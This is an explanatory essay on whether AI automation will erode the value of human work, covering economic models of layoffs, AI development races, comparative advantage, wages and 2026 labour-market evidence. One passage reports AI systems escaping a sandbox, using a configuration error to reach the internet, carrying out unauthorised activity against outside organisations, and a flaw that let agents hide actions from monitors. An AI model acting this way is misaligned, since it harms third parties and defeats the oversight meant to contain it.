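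Firms may all keep their staff or all automate. Either outcome can sustain itself, and firms' expectations of one another may decide which one they get. A firm that believed its rivals would keep their staff would have no reason to replace its own, so a credible promise or a temporary subsidy for employers could be enough to prevent automation. In the paper's numerical illustration, however, this holds only for AI systems that need a moderate amount of supervision. Firms keep human teams when the systems need a lot of supervision, and automation becomes the dominant strategy again when they need very little. If that is right, voluntary restraint is easiest to arrange before machines can work unattended.

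### Whether spending would really fall

Both models assume that companies lose sales when workers lose wages. Several economists had already disputed that assumption in February 2026, when Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published a fictional history of an AI slump in 2028.

Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepted that investors and workers hurt by AI would cut their spending. But if AI raises productivity, it also lowers prices, so people who still have their incomes can spend more on other things. He thought this could fail if the losers were so deep in debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, but he saw no evidence of such debt. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that AI companies cannot earn billions from a flood of new goods unless most people can afford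 to buy them. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, added that the hundreds of billions going into data centres also count as spending.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that excess automation shrinks when owners spend some of their profits on the industry's products. To remove it, though, the owners would have to spend enough of each saving to replace the lost sales. In the ten-firm example, that means spending 12 for every 10 saved, which is impossible. This result is less decisive because the model contains only one industry. Money that an owner spends on a data centre disappears from the model, but in reality a builder or chip maker receives it. They argue that adding more industries would worsen the problem, since layoffs in one would reduce sales in all of them, but it would also add the industries that receive the owners' money.

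Falling prices also complicate the model. In its basic version, firms produce exactly as much after the layoffs as before, so the fall in spending only lowers the price. Fired workers are worse off, but anyone with a steady income can buy more. The paper acknowledges that its measure, which is in money, understates the gain in real consumption when machines also raise output. Wages might fall too, which would weaken the reason to automate, but in the model this removes the problem entirely only once a worker earns little more than the machine costs.

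Governments can support spending. Marginal Revolution expects central banks to do this easily, since people would gladly invest any extra money. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) argues more cautiously that lower interest rates can steady spending for a while and prevent a credit crunch, but cannot restore labour's share of income or create new tasks for people.

The critics have the stronger argument about a slump, at least until layoffs are far larger than any so far. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas claim only to have found a weakness in the economy, and they say that its telltale sign, profits falling amid mass layoffs, would require faster displacement than has yet occurred. But the critics' argument does little to weaken premise 1. If total spending holds up, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the full 10 instead of 8.8, so it has more reason to automate. The argument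 does weaken the idea that owners are trapped, since they would be getting what they want.

Spending can also stay high when little of it comes from ordinary people. Albrecht thinks it incoherent to imagine consumption collapsing while investment booms, because nobody would invest in AI unless someone had the income to buy what it produced. Kulveit and colleagues imagine almost exactly that combination, in an economy where machines mostly build more computing infrastructure. One obstacle to such an economy is finance, because workers' savings help to pay for machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "breakaway" for the point at which capital and artificial labour generate enough saving to maintain and extend automation. Before that point, lower wages could slow automation by reducing workers' savings, without anyone deciding to slow it.

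### Racing to build first

The companies that develop AI compete on speed as well as cost, and precautions take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus precaution finishes first. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

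If no team knows how able any team is, including itself, each chooses precautions of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their hostility to one another, and μ measures how much differences in ability matter compared with precautions. Suppose μ = 1 and there are two teams that regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster, so that e = 1. Each takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is one half. With five such teams, it is four fifths. If the two teams instead regard a rival's success as half as good as their own, e is one half, so they take every precaution and the risk disappears. In this model, reducing hostility between competitors could do as much good as reducing their number.

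The model's oddest result is that more information can make disaster more likely. If the two hostile teams learn their own abilities, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, and in this example it is also two thirds if they learn each other's. A team that discovers it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader also takes risks when it sees a rival close behind. This is an argument for keeping capabilities private, but not for hiding precautions from outside inspectors, because the teams in the model learn only about ability, not about safety.

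A team in this race bears some of the harm it causes, because a disaster is bad for the winner too, so teams usually keep some precautions. The ten firms, by contrast, replace their workers without restraint. The race also has a finish line and a single moment when things go wrong. Gradual disempowerment has neither, so the model helps explain why companies might build AI too fast but explains little about how people lose influence afterwards.

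### Other pressures to adopt

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures that push firms towards AI, including competition and scalability. Competition can push firms to hand over decisions about investment and supplies as well as routine tasks, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may fall behind one that does not. AI is also scalable. It is cheap to copy and can work without rest anywhere in the world, so investors have reason to prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

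Regulation adds a third pressure to replace workers with AI. An employer must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet workplace safety standards, while a firm that uses AI faces few comparable costs. This pressure is the easiest for a government to remove, because it can change the rules for employers or for firms that use AI. An automation tax would partly remove it.

The last pressure is falling investment in human skills. If students and employers expect machines to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the skills it requires, and the resulting shortage of skilled people becomes another reason to use machines. The expectation is partly self-fulfilling, much as it is in Banerjee and Wang's model. Kulveit and colleagues base all four pressures on reasoning about incentives and do not measure how strong any of them is.

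### What competitors did in 2026

At the start of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined total of at least $640 billion that year. By October the total had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to the quarterly tally *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Only Microsoft lowered its plan between July and October. It cut $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre operators could invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026).

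This spending is consistent with each company fearing that it would fall behind, but also with each expecting large profits and being willing to spend the money even without rivals. The sums also do not measure the replacement of workers, since the same data centres run search engines and online shops. As an example of deployment, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. His prediction shows what one manager expected of other firms, but it does not show that he would have preferred to keep the staff.

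Shareholders can evidently restrain companies' spending when they doubt that it will earn the money back. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. After the companies published their results, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell by 13 per cent, while the share price of Microsoft, the only one of the four with cash to spare, barely changed. Until then, though, the companies had mostly covered the gap by borrowing. According to LaC News24, the four and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

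OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. Training had evidently restarted by September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and the company paused again. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

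The repairs may not have been complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

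The pauses show that a company in a race can stop even when its rivals do not. They do not contradict the layoff model, because OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. It had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a company whose systems break into other people's computers can expect to lose customers and face lawsuits. In the ten-firm example, by contrast, nine tenths of the damage falls on other firms. Companies seem able to hold back for a short time when they would bear the harm themselves. Stopping for years to protect other people's jobs or influence would be much harder, and neither pause had that purpose.

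On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The term here refers to AI in general, since President Trump told federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to monitor models during training and use, and to submit to internal checks, outside audits and board review. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A binding version would remove each American signatory's fear that the others might cheat, though not its fear of foreign competitors.

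On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date.

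Two months after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable, but it was too early to know whether the companies would keep to it. If they do, the accord could discourage the corner-cutting that Armstrong and his co-authors modelled. But the commitments concern how closely a company watches its models, so a signatory could honour all of them while building larger systems and replacing workers as quickly as before. The federal government does not want a slower race. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World".

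## What human work would be worth beside capable machines

Premise 2 is that machines will do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people can. People might still have jobs, and their pay might even rise. The reason is comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo worked out in the early nineteenth century for trade between countries.

### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

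Suppose an office has contracts to draft and customers' calls to answer, and a machine is faster than a human at both:

| In one hour | Contracts | or calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | 20 | 40 |
| **Human** | 1 | 10 |

The machine gives up 20 contracts when it spends an hour on calls, or half a contract per call. The human gives up only a tenth of a contract per call, so less drafting is lost when she answers the calls, even though she is four times slower. Suppose the machine's owner gives her three contracts for answering ten calls. This frees 15 minutes of the machine's time, in which it can draft five contracts, so the owner gains two. She would have drafted one contract in the hour working alone, so she also gains two. Any payment between one and five contracts benefits both sides.

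The gain exists only because machine time is scarce. An owner with idle machines would let them answer the calls and pay her nothing.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. The owner will never pay more for ten calls than 15 minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $80 an hour, the human can earn up to $20 an hour. If better chips cut the price to $2, she can earn at most 50 cents. She still gains from trade, because she can draft only one contract an hour and a contract now sells for 10 cents. Whether she can live on 50 cents an hour depends on other prices. If machines also make her food, clothes and medicine, their prices may have fallen as fast as her wage, in which case she loses nothing. If her food and rent cost as much as before, she cannot survive on what she earns.

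### An economy in which nobody would be missed

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out the long-run consequences of this logic. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, assumes that developers learn how to do every kind of useful work with compute, although some kinds may take enormous amounts of it, and that the stock of compute grows without limit. He includes physical work, for which "compute" also covers the energy that machines use.

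For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute that firms devote to that work, and α is the compute it takes to match one person. Before anyone knows how to automate a task, its α is infinite. Total output depends on the amounts of all the different kinds of work, and doubling every kind doubles output.

Restrepo then divides work into two classes. *Bottleneck* work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. *Supplementary* work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests that this class may include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

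In the long run machines take on all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. The number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing, so if only people answered calls, the economy would eventually have far too many contracts and too few people to answer the phone. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, although the principle might suggest that machines should do some jobs and leave the rest to people. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's own example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. A very large country makes both goods, and its costs set the prices.

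In the office example, this means that some machines also answer calls. The price of a call is then half a contract, because a machine gives up half a contract to answer one. The human therefore earns five contracts an hour, the most any owner would pay. Restrepo's general result follows the same pattern. A worker's wage approaches the value of the compute needed to reproduce her work, in whichever of her tasks is hardest to reproduce. Employers will not pay more, because a machine could do the work for that amount, and competition keeps them from paying less. People who do supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because firms would automate the work if they earned more.

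If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute and H is the whole human workforce measured in compute. People and machines now simply add up, and the labour share is H/(Q + H). The human in the office is worth a quarter of a machine. With ten machines for every person, the labour share is 2.4 per cent. With a thousand it is 0.025 per cent, yet she still earns five contracts an hour.

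Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, the economy's present computers at 10²¹, and the possible long-run total at 10⁵⁴. On these figures, today's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and they would have to double roughly 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains. Each doubling after that would come closer than the last to halving the labour share. Brains are only a rough guide, because a machine might need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

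In Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI, even as labour's share of income vanishes. To prove this, he imagines a zone without AGI, where a small but representative group of workers produces things in the old way and earns the old wages. If they produced more there than they add to the AGI economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output. In efficient markets, such a move would already have happened, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high as those inside it. The office worker is a small-scale example. Without machines, an hour of her work was worth one contract or ten calls, and now it is worth five contracts or ten calls.

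Mookherjee and Ray reach a similar conclusion from a different premise, that a person can keep acquiring machines indefinitely but cannot copy her own labour. As capital accumulates, firms gradually automate and labour's share of income falls to zero, but real wages could rise for ever.

In Restrepo's model, wages stop rising once machines do all the work, unless technology keeps improving. He also considers an economy where machines do the science. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and new ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 1 in his notation), technology improves by 20 per cent a year and output grows by 40 per cent. Better technology also makes every worker more productive, so his formula implies that wages would grow by 20 per cent a year, even as their share of income shrank towards zero.

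Individual workers can still lose out as automation proceeds. If a shortage of compute delays automation, pay in each occupation changes smoothly and total wages rise throughout. If know-how is the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and pay can jump up or down. When machines learn the last task that a group of workers can do, that group's pay always falls, because the workers lose their monopoly on work the economy badly needed.

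Restrepo's title refers to a loss that wages do not measure. If half of all people stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". Premise 2 could therefore be true of people paid more than anyone is now. Kulveit and colleagues would still expect those people to lose influence, because nobody would need them.

### From partial to full automation

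In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider it "much less assured" that workers would gain, because his proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no computers at all. Today's workers already use a lot of automation, and moving from partial to full automation might hurt them. Thompson and David Autor found that wages have fallen where automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. The discussants also question whether workers would receive the full value of what they produce if the shareholders of AI firms acquired overwhelming political power.

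An earlier model, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), shows how much the starting point matters. It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others.

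In one example, machines have ten times the capacity of the human workforce. As machines take over the first tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their labour becomes more valuable because it is scarce relative to machines. Wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 per cent of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85 per cent as people crowd into too few tasks, and they stop falling when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks. From then on, a worker earns the same as an equal amount of machine capacity, even though she can still do things that machines cannot.

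According to their formula, the wage at the bottom equals the wage before any automation, and the wage at the peak is nearly seven times higher. So full automation could leave workers no worse off than they were without machines, as Restrepo argues, and still ruin workers who start near the peak, as the discussants argue. Nobody knows how close the present economy is to the peak.

The example holds the number of machines constant. When investment adds more of them, people become scarce again and wages recover, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They simulate four versions of it:

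- **Business as usual.** There are always some tasks too complex for machines, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remainder each year. Wages and output rise for ever, about as fast as they did in rich countries over the past century.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Machines eventually do everything. Output grows much faster than under business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
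- **AGI in five years.** Growth is faster still, and the collapse starts in year 3, according to Korinek's summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).
- **A burst of automation.** Machines quickly take over a large part of all work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse and then grow again once enough capital has accumulated.

The two AGI periods come from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The result for wages does not depend on the exact date or on how much people save. If machines can do every task, wages collapse in this model however much capital there is. If humans always keep some tasks, the outcome depends on how many tasks machines learn and how fast.

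### When machines bid for land

Restrepo's proof depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. Thompson and colleagues object that materials such as rare earth minerals may also limit growth. Restrepo acknowledges the problem. A zone without AGI would need land and energy, and its inhabitants would have to outbid the AGI economy for both.

As an invented example, suppose an acre can either feed two people or hold solar panels that power ten machines that each do one person's work. Each machine's hardware costs $9,000 a year. An employer will pay a worker no more than it costs to replace her with a machine, which is $9,000 a year plus the rent on a tenth of an acre. Growing her food takes half an acre.

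| Yearly rent per acre | Highest possible wage | Land to feed one person |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $9,200 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | $19,000 | $50,000 |

Once the rent passes $22,500, she cannot afford enough food even if she spends her entire wage on it, although her pay has kept rising. In the last row she earns about twice as much as in the first and could buy twice as many manufactured goods, but only 38 per cent of the food she needs. She cannot go back to farming for herself because she has no land. This is how robot industries outbid people in Moravec's scenario.

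Rents would rise this far only if machines had already filled the deserts, the seas and other places where they do not compete with crops. Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of energy and usable land, which would delay or prevent such a shortage. But in an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals eventually stops growth, and wages collapse too.

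Restrepo notes that even if land is scarce, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. A worker who owned half an acre could grow her own food, or lease the land for $50,000 a year. Restrepo takes comfort in the fact that people "own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of humanity as a whole, but many people own no land, while everyone owns their own labour. Premise 4 concerns the separate question of whether people could rely on property instead of wages.

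### Whether people are like horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines made redundant. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff counts 25 million working horses a century ago and fewer than 7 million horses today, almost all of them "out to pasture". Comparative advantage applied to horses too. A horse could still pull a cart after lorries arrived, but its earnings no longer covered its feed and stable, so its owner did not replace it when it died.

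The analogy with horses is weaker for people who can change jobs or own property. Autor points out that the car put coachmen out of work but created many new occupations in the motor industry and elsewhere. Horses could not take those jobs, and they owned no land, bought nothing and had no vote. The analogy best fits someone with only her labour to sell, in an economy where machines learn each new job as quickly as she does. Like most of the remaining horses, she would then depend on someone who wanted to support her.

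### How better machines could make everyone poorer

In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, workers lose out while the economy grows very fast, so there would be plenty to share with them. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) ask in *Robots Are Us* whether the whole economy could shrink instead.

People in the model live for two periods of 30 to 40 years. They work in the first and live off their savings in the second, and they leave nothing to their children. The economy produces two goods, called corn and prayer. Machines make corn from equipment and computer code, while prayer stands for services that only people can provide. Some workers can either write code or provide prayer. At first, code becomes useless after one period, but a technical advance then means that 70 per cent of it stays usable in the next.

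New code is suddenly worth more because it lasts, so coders earn more and workers leave prayer for coding. But old code piles up, and each new generation of coders has to compete with what earlier generations wrote, so wages fall. Since only young workers save, lower wages mean less saving, and part of their savings goes into buying old code instead of new equipment. In the long run there is over 50 per cent more code but 65 per cent less equipment, and the economy produces less than before.

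In the first simulation of the October 2018 revision, national income rises by 7.8 per cent but ends 4.2 per cent below its starting point. Wages end 24.8 per cent lower, and the labour share falls from 75 to 57.5 per cent. The generation that is young when the advance occurs gains the equivalent of 14.2 per cent in lifetime consumption, while people born in the long run are 16.5 per cent worse off.

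These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2017) ran the same scenario with a different price index in a version published under the same title. Income first rose by 16 per cent and then ended 13 per cent down, and wages fell by 32 per cent. The assumption about saving matters even more. Young workers save a fifth of their income in the simulation above. If they save 85 per cent, income ends 16.8 per cent higher than it began and wages fall by only 2.2 per cent. If equipment and code can fully replace each other, nobody becomes poorer.

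The economy in Korinek and Suh's model grows partly because they assume a household that lives forever. When equipment becomes scarce and earns a high return, that household saves more, which corrects the shortage. Kotlikoff considers this unrealistic. He sees hardly any evidence that people in rich countries save for later generations, and he says that older generations spend what they have and leave debts and environmental damage behind.

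The assumption in *Robots Are Us* that only young workers add to the stock of capital is also extreme. Companies and very rich owners reinvest too, and if the owners of machines put their profits into more machines, the economy need not shrink when wages fall. Labour's share of income falls in every simulation in the 2018 revision, so that result is more robust than the fall in total income.

Benzell and colleagues find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline. Limiting how much people work makes the decline worse, because workers then earn and save even less.

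### What could keep human work valuable

The pessimistic results depend on machines being able to do almost everything. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects some tasks to remain unautomated for a long time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Very rapid growth would require machines to take over the vast majority of these weak links.

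Tasks that machines can't do, or weak links, can make the people who do them more valuable. If a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and a machine does nine of them instantly, the worker can complete ten jobs in the time one used to take. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that labour therefore does best if AI is far better than humans at the jobs it takes over. A machine that costs 95 per cent as much as the worker it replaces hardly lowers prices, but she still loses her job. If the machine costs only 5 per cent as much, the product becomes much cheaper, and people can spend what they save on things that still require human work. But the article does not assume that AI replaces all human labour, and if machines learn to do the tenth task too, the worker's labour is no longer scarce.

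New kinds of work might appear as fast as machines take over the old ones. In an influential model from 2018, Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu assumed that only humans could create new tasks, so people always had something to do. Kotlikoff replies that AI already helps to invent drugs and other products, and that very few people have ever invented anything. Korinek and Suh object instead that a new job is a new combination of old abilities. For example, writing prompts for AI systems involves setting a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before such systems existed. A machine that could do each of these things could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

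Customers may also prefer a person. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for almost any lack of human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better doctor for their sick child because it was an AI. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want the cure, but much less so for sport.

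If people always spent a fifth of national income on services they wanted only from other people, the providers would earn that fifth however many machines there were. If the American economy grew to twelve times its present size, that fifth would be four times what all American workers earn now, assuming they now receive 60 per cent of national income. Restrepo excludes this outcome by assuming that compute can replace every kind of work.

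The money might go to very few people, as it does in professional sport. They would also have little leverage, because a country can do without footballers for a season but not without the people who run its power stations. Reserving certain jobs for humans by law or custom would spread the money more evenly. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Such rules would have to survive competition from countries that reserved fewer jobs.

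Even machines that can do a job may take decades to spread. AEI's *The Economics of AI and the Impending Robot Takeover Part I* reports that AT&T employed about 180,000 switchboard operators at the peak in the 1930s. Automation began in earnest only in the 1960s and 1970s, and the last manual switchboards stayed in use for another twenty years. Thompson and colleagues cite research which found that, for many tasks computer vision can already perform, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

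They also doubt that compute will keep getting cheaper as quickly as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have made up for this so far. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware provided a 45-fold gain. If algorithmic progress slowed as well, developers could add computing power only by spending proportionately more.

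Switchboards and tractors are imperfect guides to how quickly offices will adopt AI, because offices already have much of the equipment they need. They are better guides to physical work, which requires building and maintaining robots. In either case, a delay gives people time to save, retrain or change the law, but it does not change what they would earn once machines could do everything.

The models give such different answers mainly because they differ over what stays scarce and who saves:

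| Assumption | Wages | Economy | Model or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all work; only compute and human skill are scarce | Total at least as high as without computers, but capped by the cost of compute | Grows with compute; labour share goes to zero | Restrepo |
| The same, and machines also do science | Rise with technology | Grows faster than wages; labour share goes to zero | Restrepo |
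| Machines also compete with people for scarce land | May not buy enough food | Can be rich; landowners gain | Invented land example |
| Some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and machines learn the rest slowly | Rise for ever | Grows at roughly its historical pace | Korinek and Suh |
| Machines can do every task within 5 to 20 years | Collapse | Grows much faster than before | Korinek and Suh |
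| Machines take over many tasks at once, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover | Keeps growing | Korinek and Suh |
| Code becomes durable; young workers save 20 per cent | End 24.8 per cent lower | Income ends 4.2 per cent lower | Benzell and colleagues |
| Code becomes durable; young workers save 85 per cent | End 2.2 per cent lower | Income ends 16.8 per cent higher | Benzell and colleagues |
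| People always spend a fifth of national income on human services | Rise with the economy | Labour share stays at a fifth or more | Invented spending example |

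## Whether human work is losing its value so far

Most of the economic models in which workers fare badly assume machines that can do nearly everything, and no such machines exist yet. Economists can still check whether jobs and pay have begun to change as premise 2 implies. The clearest changes so far are among young people in office jobs, and researchers disagree about how much AI has contributed to them.

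### The American economy as a whole

In May, ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026) cited Federal Reserve Bank of New York unemployment rates of 4.2 per cent overall and 5.6 per cent for recent graduates. Economists call an occupation exposed to AI if current systems could do or speed up many of its tasks, whether or not employers use them. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were already putting people out of work across the economy, the rise should be clearly larger in the most exposed occupations.

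Many firms have barely started to use AI. In the Census Bureau's business survey, 3.7 per cent of firms reported using it in September 2023, according to Employ America. More recently, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so the early and late figures are not strictly comparable. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether it has automated a whole department or only uses AI to draft an occasional letter.

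The labour share has fallen, as premise 2 predicts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. This measure covers only non-farm businesses, so it differs from the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues use. Much of the decline came in the 2000s, long before firms had language models, and economists still disagree about its causes.

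### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 jobs at the start, the exposed occupations now have 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 they would have if they had grown like the rest. Nearly half of that gap is missed growth, and the rest is a fall in employment.

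Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6 per cent across the whole sample and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of requests to its Claude models, which separate requests that hand over a task from those in which a person and Claude work on it together. In occupations one standard deviation above average for handing over tasks, employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference shrank with age. Working together with Claude was associated with slightly faster job growth for people over 40. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

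Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs that are more exposed to AI and those that are less exposed. That counts against the idea that machines are already capping wages, although employers seldom cut pay quickly and the pay records don't include bonuses or shares.

The 19 per cent figure may overstate AI's effect. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education, their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from 18 points to 9. The adjustment could be removing an effect of the pandemic, which disrupted schooling. It could also be removing part of AI's own effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, but they had lost that gain by November 2022, so a return to normal cannot explain what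 followed.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in others. Some young people who would once have joined a large company may have found similar work at employers that ADP's sample covers poorly. Such a shift between employers would not be evidence that young people's work is losing its value.

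*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US graduates. This is compatible with the payroll figures, because a graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) puts underemployment among US graduates at 42 per cent. Unemployment figures are a good measure of how many people cannot get hired at all, which is the outcome expected under the strongest form of premise 2, but a poor measure of how many have had to settle for worse jobs.

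The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not to blame for rising unemployment among young graduates, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. This argument is weakened by the fact that many workers without degrees are also exposed to AI. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) found that 37 per cent of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no bachelor's degree, many of them in office and administrative jobs. In their data, the number of graduates in exposed occupations rose while the number of non-graduates fell.

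### The case for blaming remote work

People can do many of the most AI-exposed jobs from home, so comparing exposed and unexposed jobs may really measure the effects of remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. On its own, a large difference in AI exposure (two standard deviations) predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. An equally large difference in exposure to remote work predicts the same fall. When Lambert and Schindler estimate both effects together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

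Remote work may make managers less willing to hire beginners, because it is harder to train and supervise people they rarely meet. The Daily Upside reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 per cent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 per cent in 2022–2025, and that the New York Fed attributes 64 per cent of the rise since the pandemic to remote work. Temple University (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work but found no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

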